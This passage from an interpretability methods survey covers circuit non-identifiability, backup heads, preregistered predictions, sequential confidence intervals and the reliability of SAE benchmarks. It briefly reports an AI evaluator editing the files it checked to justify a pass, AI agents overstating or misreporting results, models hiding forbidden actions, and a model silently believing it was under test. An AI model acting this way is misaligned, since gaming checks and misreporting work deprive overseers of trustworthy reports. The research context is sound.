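Better data and better searches would reduce instability, but they can't produce a unique answer if several explanations satisfy the criterion exactly, a problem called non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with networks small enough to check exhaustively.

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a standalone network and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in all.

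A single neuron can have more than one valid interpretation. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 or 0.6 when one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the researcher counts activations above 0.3 as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 0.8. Both interpretations fit every input, and each gives the neurons in the next layer a different role.

Starting from a candidate algorithm didn't narrow the explanations to one. XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches between algorithm and neurons, including some for each algorithm.

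The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, but multiple readings remained. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

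These totals count two circuits separately even if they differ by only one edge, so not every circuit counted is a wholly different mechanism. But the example also includes different algorithms with perfect scores, which are harder to dismiss. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so the number of rivals to a typical published circuit is unknown.

### A network with two sufficient pathways

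*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a simpler case. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. In the weekday example, X could record whether the prompt mentions Tuesday, and A and B could be two components that both carry that signal. The table shows what the network does and what three possible circuits predict when any node outside the circuit stays at 0.

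| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns show the usual test of faithfulness, which all three circuits pass. Preferring the smallest circuit gives a worse result, because it rules out the only complete circuit and provides no way to choose between the other two, which are mirror images. When each node is set separately, as in the last two columns, only the circuit with both nodes passes.

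The direction of the intervention also affects which nodes a search finds. Suppose X is 1 and a search corrupts one node at a time. Corrupting A doesn't change the output, because B still produces it, so the search discards A and then finds that B is essential. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the search method used in the Pythia study, acknowledges that its methods miss one input to such OR gates. Starting with both nodes corrupted and restoring one at a time reveals both, since restoring either one recovers the output.

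The reverse is true for an AND gate, where the output needs both inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that corrupting either input reveals the whole gate, while restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore combines corrupting and restoring inputs.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates three problems that can all make explanations vary, each with its own remedy.

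Estimation error comes from having too few examples or runs. More data reduces it, and so does repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. This kind of voting raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. It would not help with the network with two pathways, because the researcher has already seen every possible input.

Underspecification means that the class of permitted explanations is too flexible for the evidence, and the remedy is to narrow that class. For the neuron that could be AND or OR, requiring the cut-off to fall in the widest gap between activations would leave only OR. But that rule is an assumption, and a researcher who chose it for convenience would get a unique answer without learning anything about the network.

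Redundant pathways call for richer interventions than testing each component alone. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, three attention heads help write the correct name, but ablating all three lowers the model's margin of 2.57 by only 0.28 because eight known backup heads compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a completely dormant backup head can look identical to an irrelevant one in any test of individual components in the intact model.

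To solve this, they measure the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again after removing the three main heads, then rank heads by how much the effect increases. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much the model is damaged.

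Even this leaves two rival accounts of what the backups do. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant until the main heads fail, while Ahmad and colleagues see them as opposing the main signal all along. Both accounts predict a compensating change when the signal is removed completely, so distinguishing them requires weakening it in steps. Dormant backups should do nothing at first and then respond, whereas constant opposition should change linearly with the signal.

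In the four larger models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between, with R² from 0.65 to 0.91. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal. This favours constant opposition as the explanation for those seven, but some of the other three could still be heads that switch on.

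In a large network, a researcher often won't know which intervention would distinguish between rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the remaining explanations, for example as "either pathway is sufficient", instead of picking one.

### Stability at a coarser level

A defender of mechanistic claims can reply that these tests measure stability at the wrong level. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that circuit-level algorithms remain fairly consistent across training and model size, even when the components that carry them out change. They also cite evidence that individual SAE features often differ between training runs, although the subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

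The copying task supports this reply. The model performs it using induction heads and the earlier heads that feed them, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that between 85 and 100 per cent of this mechanism lay in the edges common to all five conditions. The claim "the model copies using induction heads" is therefore much more stable than any list of edges. An overlap threshold of 0.8 is reasonable for a claim about particular edges, but it would wrongly reject the claim about induction heads.

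Moving to a coarser level doesn't guarantee stability, since Mahale's layer claims were very coarse and still conflicted. Those claims were only about where a circuit was, however, and nobody has applied the same grid of specifications to claims about algorithms. A coarse claim can also be stable just because it is vague. "Attention heads move information about names" would hold under every specification, but it would also fit most rival circuits. The claim has to remain specific enough that an intervention could provide evidence against it.

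### Re-running the code

All these comparisons assume that the original result came from the analysis its authors described. The automated evaluator in *The Story is Not the Science* tested that assumption on ten replications by AI agents of known results, ten open-ended projects by agents, and ten code repositories by human researchers. It ran the original code, repeated the experiments without access to the final report, compared the results, and tested the findings on new data or models.

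Over 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. That figure overstates the number of unreliable findings, because the checks also penalised redundant code and errors that the agents later fixed. The individual cases are more informative:

- One agent's report gave a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. The code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention, and the full dataset gave 0.72.
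- A human-written repository lacked the code for its probing analysis and for its tests against attacks, although the paper reported results for both.
- One agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for the indirect-object task, when the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance.
- Another claimed that a circuit was important, when removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing a random one.

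A careful reader might catch the last two from the reported numbers, but the first two required access to the code. To measure how much that access mattered, the researchers also tested one version of the evaluator that saw only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with human experts fell from above 80 per cent to about 45 per cent on average. Both versions missed problems and also failed projects that should have passed.

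The evaluator caught 67 of the 87 problems that the human experts found. It missed, for example, that a reported effect of 0.13 came from a single translation task rather than the average over all tasks, as claimed. Each project had only one human reviewer, and the reviewers also co-wrote the study. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, until the researchers restricted its access.

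Re-running code and varying the analysis catch different errors. An exact re-run repeats the original choices, so it can't reveal that another reasonable choice would have changed the claim. A multiverse analysis can reveal that, but a fault in the shared code could affect every specification. Mahale's study relied on one software library, and the only fault it reports in that library was easy to notice because it stopped the program.

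## Advance predictions and usefulness on a task

Re-running an analysis or varying its settings tests choices researchers have already made. As another safeguard, they can commit to a prediction before seeing the data.

### Why a prediction is harder to pass than a fit

Suppose a researcher tests 15 false ideas about what the weekday feature does, each on the same prompts at p < 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one idea passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 per cent. The researcher can then report that idea as an explanation that fits the data. On fresh prompts, it has only a 5 per cent chance of passing again. But the fresh data help only if the researcher fixes the prompts, the measure and the threshold before the test, because changing any of these afterwards can make a failed prediction appear to pass.

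The prediction must also differ from what rival explanations predict. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine wording. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to doctors or to men, and only a response to doctors would show that the model infers gender from profession. No number of replications on similar text would distinguish the two explanations. A sentence about a male nurse would, since the neuron should fire only if it responds to men. Hu and colleagues see precise candidate mechanisms as a source of such predictions.

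### Blind prediction on 300 networks

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) makes advance prediction the first stage of a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Researchers derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism and register the rule for judging it before generating test data from networks not used to develop the idea.

In the second stage, the researcher intervenes by editing weights or holding activations at fixed values. The researcher uses controls and several strengths of intervention, and reports how the effect changes with strength. In the third stage, the researcher tests the claim on a new distribution without retuning any settings. The claim can fail this test even if the network performs well on the new data, because the network might do so by some other means.

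Bugaud tried the procedure on Elman networks, simple networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The claim concerned hidden-state dimensions that do not vary with the input. On 300 fresh networks, the blind prediction had an AUROC of 0.97, meaning it would rank a random positive case above a random negative one 97 per cent of the time. At the preregistered cut-off, 97.8 per cent of its positive predictions were correct, and it identified 92.0 per cent of the actual positives. All 393 edits to the hypothesised mechanism caused the expected break. With every setting frozen, the claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

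Thirteen of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed their preregistered thresholds. This is the most reassuring result because it shows that the procedure can reject ideas its user considered worth testing. The perfect scores are strong, but if the 160 tests were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 1.9 per cent would still be compatible with seeing no failures.

Bugaud designed the framework for claims about populations of networks and gives sample-size guidelines for each stage. Training 300 large language models to test one claim is impractical, so a researcher studying a single model would have to use fresh prompts instead, which can confirm the claim only for that model.

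### Four thresholds set in advance

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set numerical thresholds for a complete explanation of one small transformer. The network has about 104,000 parameters and processes sequences of three kinds of brackets. At each position it outputs the bracket's type, the nesting depth, and whether the sequence is still valid. The explanation is a specification that assigns each part of the network a role, such as counting depth for an attention head. McCann then applied the specification to four more networks trained from different starting points.

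| Test | Threshold | Original network | Other four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: average divergence between the specified outputs and the network's | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.000024 to 0.000190, three pass |
| Weights: largest mean squared difference after the best alignment found | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298, all fail |
| Patching: correlation between predicted and measured effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69, all fail |
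| Ablation: correlation between predicted and measured effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69, all fail |

Three of the four results for the original network look like clear passes, but McCann says that all three are trivial. The weights match because the specification is an annotated copy of the network itself. The two correlations are high because the method of prediction is mathematically equivalent to the measurement. Let g(t) be the output when a component's activation is a fraction t of the way from its average value to its actual value. The method, integrated gradients, adds up the slope of g along that path:

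∫₀¹ g′(t) dt = g(1) − g(0).

The right-hand side is the effect of replacing the activation with its average, which is exactly what the ablation measures. The correlations are below 1 only because the calculation uses 32 steps instead of a continuous path.

The original plan had neither problem. McCann had intended to compile the specification from a hand-written program, which could have differed from the network. McCann first predicted the effects with attribution patching, which used only the slope at t = 1, and the predictions' correlations with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across the five networks. McCann changed both methods and disclosed the changes. The thresholds stayed the same, but three of the tests became impossible to fail. Setting a threshold in advance therefore offers little protection if the researcher can still change what goes into the measurement.

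The behaviour test narrowly failed, and McCann reported the failure instead of loosening the threshold. McCann traced most of the divergence to the depth output (0.000363), where the network splits its probability between neighbouring depths. The validity output was also slightly over the limit, at 0.000122. For the original network, this test compared the outputs with the correct answers, so a score of 0.000174 means that the network typically gave the right answer a probability of about 99.98 per cent. This is a demanding test of task performance, but it does not show whether the specification correctly describes the network's internals.

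McCann also built a null control by blurring the weights that produce the depth output. The blurred copy's behaviour score was 977 times worse than the real network's, and the copy also failed the weights test. The tests can therefore detect a seriously wrong network, though this copy's errors were obvious from its outputs.

The informative failures came from the other four networks, which shared the original's input and output weights and so could differ only in their interiors. Most of them behaved as specified, but the specification's predictions about which components matter did not hold in these networks. The patching and ablation results are a single measurement reported twice. Each correlation covers only ten components, so the values are imprecise, but they are still far below 0.99.

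To find out why, McCann applied an SAE trained on the original network to the others. Its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. After McCann rotated each network's activations to line up with the original's, using one batch of data to fit the rotation, the SAE explained 97.6 to 99.0 per cent of their variance. The same correction restored 85 to 99 per cent across nine separately trained Pythia-70M models. The networks seem to hold much the same information along differently oriented axes, so a claim about a particular direction applies to one training run. Rotation doesn't account for all the differences. After rotation, the activity of individual SAE features still had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 between pairs of Pythia models, depending on the layer. In the small networks, no rotation that McCann tried brought the weights under the threshold.

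### Checking results as they arrive

Few interpretability projects follow a fixed plan. A researcher might look at the result after 100 prompts, run 400 more because it seems promising, and stop when the result is convincing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides confidence intervals that remain valid when the number of prompts is decided this way.

The researcher first has to define the quantity being estimated. It is an average,

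θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is an input drawn from a stated distribution, I is an intervention drawn from another stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching on the indirect-object task, the score is

Y = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted),

where g is the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one. If the margin is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2.6 after the patch, Y is 3.6/4, or 0.9. Values below 0 or above 1 count as 0 or 1.

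If the sample size n is fixed in advance, an ordinary interval for θ is the observed average plus or minus √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where δ is the permitted chance of error. For n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives ±0.030. The guarantee holds only if the result is checked once, at the planned sample size. Each extra check gives the interval another chance to miss the true value, and a researcher who stops when the result is favourable will tend to stop when chance has pushed the average in that direction. For normally distributed data, checking ten times at evenly spaced sample sizes raises the chance of at least one miss from 5 to about 19 per cent.

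The simplest correction divides the permitted error among all possible looks. The look after n observations gets

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

and these shares add up to δ, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. The researcher can now look after every observation and stop for any reason. The cost is a wider interval, ±0.070 at n = 2,000.

A second method gets much of that precision back when the scores vary little. It tests each possible value m of the true average with an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. After each score Y, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(Y − m), where λ is a stake chosen before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher therefore rules out any m for which the wealth reaches 20. If every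 score is 0.97 and the stake is 0.5, the maximum the procedure allows, then wealth bet against m = 0.90 grows by a factor of 1.035 with each score and passes 20 after 88 scores.

The results on GPT-2 small were close to this calculation. Average recovery was 0.959 to 0.972 for five sets of between 3 and 13 attention heads from the indirect-object circuit. The betting method needed 102 to 118 prompts to establish that recovery was at least 0.90. The simpler method needed at least 1,875, and for the two smallest sets it had not established this after 2,000. In a separate check on an image classifier, a simulated researcher checked the interval after every 10 observations and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Over 500 repetitions, both kinds of interval contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level requires.

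A precise estimate can still be unhelpful. Three heads recovered almost as much as 13, so a certified recovery of 0.90 does little to show which of these sets is the circuit. The choice of intervention matters even more. In the image classifier, one simplified version of the network agreed with the original 99.0 per cent of the time when each internal unit's value had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced with its value from another image. When the chance was 50 per cent, the same simplified version agreed only 68.9 per cent of the time. A paper that reported only the first figure would be accurate but misleading.

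Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* allows this by weighting each score by how often the stated distribution would choose that intervention, relative to how often the researcher's sampler did, so the estimate still applies to the stated distribution. In five runs of each method, however, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed more observations than plain random sampling. The medians were 118 and 88 to show that a poor explanation scored below 0.70, and 3,800 and 1,217 to show that a good explanation scored above 0.90.

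Unlike collecting more data on the same hypothesis, changing the hypothesis falls outside the guarantee, which covers a single quantity specified in advance. A researcher who tries ten circuits and reports the best must therefore divide the permitted error by ten. In the betting example, this raises the required wealth from 20 to 200 and the number of scores from 88 to 155. The increase in scores is modest, but the researcher has to count every circuit tried. If the results for the first ten circuits suggest an eleventh, it has to be tested on fresh data.

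### Scoring methods on three standards

Lee and colleagues say a claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears across runs and under small changes; and predictive, meaning that it specifies what will happen in conditions nobody has tried. They link each requirement to a use: repairing a known fault, detecting bad reasoning behind a good answer, and anticipating failures.

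They then score four families of methods, including concept bottleneck models, which are networks whose decisions pass through a set of concepts that experts have named.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

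Lee and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at these scores, so the table is best read as an informed opinion. Scoring whole families is also questionable, because the standards apply to individual claims. "This SAE feature is related to time" is hard to refute, but ablations in the Pythia experiments refuted or failed to support more specific claims about hundreds of SAE features. A probe's accuracy may be highly reproducible even when it comes from memorising words.

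The predictive standard has the least supporting evidence. Its main illustration is hypothetical. A researcher who had never heard of gender bias in translation might notice that a model's features for gender and profession overlap, and write test sentences that separate the two. Lee and colleagues add that such a prediction must specify a measure of overlap, since different measures imply different failures. They do not run the test on a real model.

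### Usefulness as a rival standard

An engineer might care more about whether the account of the weekday feature helps fix a calendar assistant than whether it is true. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding to include achieving practical goals as well as predicting behaviour, and some of the largest interpretability teams now prioritise practical goals.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks, which are practical jobs where the features are only a means to an end. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to trying to solve problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence. The team would choose problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage and measure progress empirically.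 In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team leader Neel Nanda recommends proxy tasks for this purpose, which are measurable stand-ins, on today's models, for safety problems that are hard to measure directly.

For the calendar assistant, the task might be to flag answers with the wrong weekday. The researcher would compare a detector based on the weekday feature with a simple probe and with a second language model that only reads the answers. The feature-based detector could perform worse than the probe even if the feature had an attractive label and passed every ablation test.

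Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, built from interpretable components, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Another is that the team has to investigate real incidents, such as models attacking real computer systems or trying to hide forbidden actions.

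These statements are about which research to do. Neither team proposes usefulness as a rule for accepting mechanistic claims, and such a rule would accept some false claims and reject some true ones.

A tool can be useful for a task even when its explanations are false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. The descriptions still helped Anthropic's auditors find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. They also improved results on a benchmark that uses deliberately misaligned models. Because a description could be wrong in several details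 and still point an auditor to the right transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. Lindsey likewise considers tools that translate activations into text too unreliable to be a primary line of defence.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An SAE that loses this much is unlikely to be a complete account of the layer. Nanda replied that nobody really knew how to evaluate SAEs, and guessed that they could be useful anyway. Both could be right, since a few good features may be enough for a particular task.

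A null control could show how much of the benefit depends on the explanation. The researcher would give the real descriptions to some auditors and descriptions taken from unrelated activations to the others, without telling them which they had received. If both groups found the same number of problems, the benefit must have come from something else, such as spending longer with the transcripts. If the real descriptions helped more, they must contain some relevant information, although individual statements could still be false.

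Rejecting a true explanation because it has no present use is also a mistake. The explanation of how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 is one of the best supported in the field, although nobody needs a transformer to do that. A method's usefulness also depends on the available alternatives, which change over time. When models wrote out most of their reasoning, a method for reading the same reasoning from their activations would have added little for someone monitoring them. The method becomes more useful as the written reasoning becomes less complete, even if it gets no more accurate.

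## Checking the metrics that score learned features

Researchers usually use a score to compare two methods or choose which feature to study. That score can be faulty in several ways. It is unreliable if it changes when someone repeats the measurement on the same SAE. It is invalid if it measures something other than the quality it is supposed to measure. It discriminates poorly if it can't separate a better SAE from a slightly worse one.

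A metric can pass one of these tests and fail another. Counting the letters in the weekday feature's label would give the same number every time, so it is reliable, but it is useless as a measure of the feature. Checking whether an SAE has any feature for weekdays might be valid, but it couldn't distinguish between two SAEs that both have one.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked all three properties for six tests of overall quality in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs.

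| Test | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a concept, such as whether a text is in French, using only the k most informative SAE features |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 and a better-tuned classifier |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a probe for profession on data where profession and gender always coincide, remove the N features most associated with gender, and measure how much of the probe's bias disappears |
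| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Train one probe for each of four professions, remove the N features that most damage one probe, and subtract the average damage to the others |
| Autointerp | One language model describes a feature, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it |
| RAVEL | Edit SAE features to change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and check that its other attributes stay the same |

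### Repeating the evaluation of one SAE

To measure reliability, Chanin ran every test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. Because the SAE stayed the same, any spread in the scores was noise.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
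| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the gap needed before a researcher who has scored two SAEs once each can conclude that they differ. If s is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin multiplied by 2.78, the 95 per cent cut-off of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

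minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

For SCR with 500 features removed, the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.022, or 0.086, so the gap between an SAE that scores 0.35 and one that scores 0.42 could be noise. The problem is worse for TPP at its standard setting of ten features, where the mean score was 0.025 and the standard deviation was 0.010. The minimum reliable difference there is 0.039, which is larger than the mean score.

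These thresholds don't transfer well between SAEs. The standard deviation of SCR with 500 features removed was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2, which gives thresholds of about 0.03 and 0.24. Chanin recommends recalculating the threshold for each SAE when precision matters.

The formula also covers only evaluation noise. Two SAEs trained by the same method from different random starts will differ too, so a gap above the threshold shows that these two SAEs score differently, not that one training method is better.

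### Comparing SAEs during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs of two architectures on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at intervals during training. Scores on a quality metric should improve as an SAE trains, and most did. But TPP with 50 or more features removed fell in all four SAEs, and SCR at its standard setting of ten fell in two.

This test assumes that more training gives better features. Reconstruction improved steadily, but the features could in principle have got worse at the same time, so the decline alone doesn't show that the metric is faulty.

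The four SAEs were deliberately very different. Researchers more often compare SAEs that differ in a single setting, so Chanin also trained four close variants of one architecture, each from three random seeds. For every score, the variance then has three sources: the variant, the training seed, and changes from one checkpoint to the next. The useful part is

variant share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint).

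For sparse probing with one feature, the seed accounted for 71% of the variance, the checkpoint for 24% and the variant for 5%. If a researcher trained each variant only once, the differences in their scores would mostly come from the seed.

In simulations with pure noise, the variant share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials, so Chanin used 0.20 as the threshold for a real difference. Only 7 of 34 scores passed. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error and the share of features that ever fire. The other three were sae-probes with one or five features and RAVEL's overall score. The variants were so similar that variation between seeds and checkpoints obscured the differences between them on most tests. The tests' rankings of these four SAEs were also almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs.

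The count of seven is approximate because the simulation treated every checkpoint as independent, whereas a lucky seed can raise the scores of a whole training run. If seeds were the only source of noise, the variant would account for about 0.25 of the variance on average, even with no real difference between variants. This casts doubt on RAVEL's result, because the seed accounted for 0.26 of its variance and the variant for 0.25. RAVEL's rankings of the four variants also agreed poorly between seeds, with an average correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.67 for the two sae-probes scores.

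The threshold on variant share can also exclude a consistent score. When 500 features were removed, differences between variants accounted for only 0.05 of the variance in TPP, because changes between checkpoints accounted for 0.94. Yet TPP ranked the variants almost identically for all three seeds, with an average correlation of 0.87. This consistency is of little use if the score falls as SAEs improve.

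### Comparing scores with known features

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so none of these results shows directly whether a score tracks their recovery. For that, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions. For each sample, the generator chooses which features are active, gives each a random strength c, and adds up their directions d with a constant b:

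x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b.

The generator imitates some complications of real networks. A few features fire far more often than the rest, and about two-thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can fire only if its parent does.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, covering five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 features, so Chanin assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent true features. As the main measure of true quality, Chanin paired each SAE direction with a different true direction and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. Chanin then built artificial versions of three tests. One sparse probing task, for example, is to detect whether true feature 1,347 is active.

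The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true quality. The rows for features outside the SAE's capacity are null controls, since a score based on those features should not correlate with quality.

| Test | k = 1 or N = 10 | k = 4 or N = 100 | k = 16 or N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, features within capacity | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, features outside capacity | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
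| TPP, features within capacity | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features outside capacity | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, features within capacity | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At its standard setting, TPP did not correlate with quality on the features the SAEs should have learned, and its correlation was higher on features they had no room for. The correlation improved when more features were removed, but at those settings TPP fell during training. None of the three settings in the table passes both tests.

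SCR looks acceptable at its standard setting. But Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions as a clear positive control, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it did. SCR is therefore a poor guide to improving SAEs.

When Chanin removed more features, better SAEs got lower SCR scores. The correlation was −0.64 with 500 of the 4,096 features removed, but removing that many is drastic, so this figure may exaggerate the problem for larger SAEs. But the correlation was already −0.31 with 50 removed, the same share as 400 features in the training experiment's 32,768-feature SAEs.

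Chanin does not trace the two failures to a single cause. Both tests use only two datasets and depend on how the researcher trains the probes. In one run that included the perfect SAE and some deliberately damaged ones, raising the probe-training batch size from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with quality from 0.79 to 0.54. Chanin also reports that the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when the generator's settings changed, but each altered setting had only five trained SAEs, too few to estimate the size of the change reliably.

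Sparse probing passed, but it stops distinguishing between SAEs once they are good. With 16 features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99 per cent accuracy on tasks about single features within its capacity, although true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Shuffling the feature directions

Another of Chanin's checks shows a gap in the best-performing tests. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. Chanin shuffled the directions among the features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The weekday feature, for example, would still fire on weekday words but might have the direction for French text. A second control had random weights and a threshold chosen to keep the usual number of features active.

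| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the scores for sparse probing, sae-probes or autointerp, because all three use only the encoder. But the shuffled SAE would be useless for ablation, because subtracting a feature would remove the wrong direction. Ablation was the test that supported 45 per cent of enriched features in the Pythia experiments. The SCR and TPP scores, which Chanin advises against using, both correctly fell to about zero in this test.

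Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six and recommends using its larger set of datasets in other tests. On this evidence, a researcher making claims about directions also needs a test that intervenes on them.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built three versions of their partly random SAEs, each with a different part frozen or restricted and the rest trained normally. The table shows results averaged over three seeds for one architecture on Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 features active per token.

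| Version | Part kept random | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | All feature directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions, which must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that determine when features fire, apart from the threshold | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

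In their headline comparison, the fully trained and partly random SAEs score nearly the same: 0.90 and 0.87 for interpretability, 0.72 and 0.69 for probing, and 0.72 and 0.73 for editing (measured with RAVEL). But the partly random scores come from different versions. The probing score is from the version with a frozen decoder, and the editing score is from the one with a soft-frozen decoder. No single version matched the trained SAE on everything.

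Across two models, three layers and two architectures, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds each, the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal.

Part of the result also follows from how the tests work. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on the encoder, which Korznikov and colleagues trained fully in both versions with restricted decoders, so the frozen encoder is the fairer control for these scores. Freezing the encoder reduced probing accuracy from 0.72 to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.50, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

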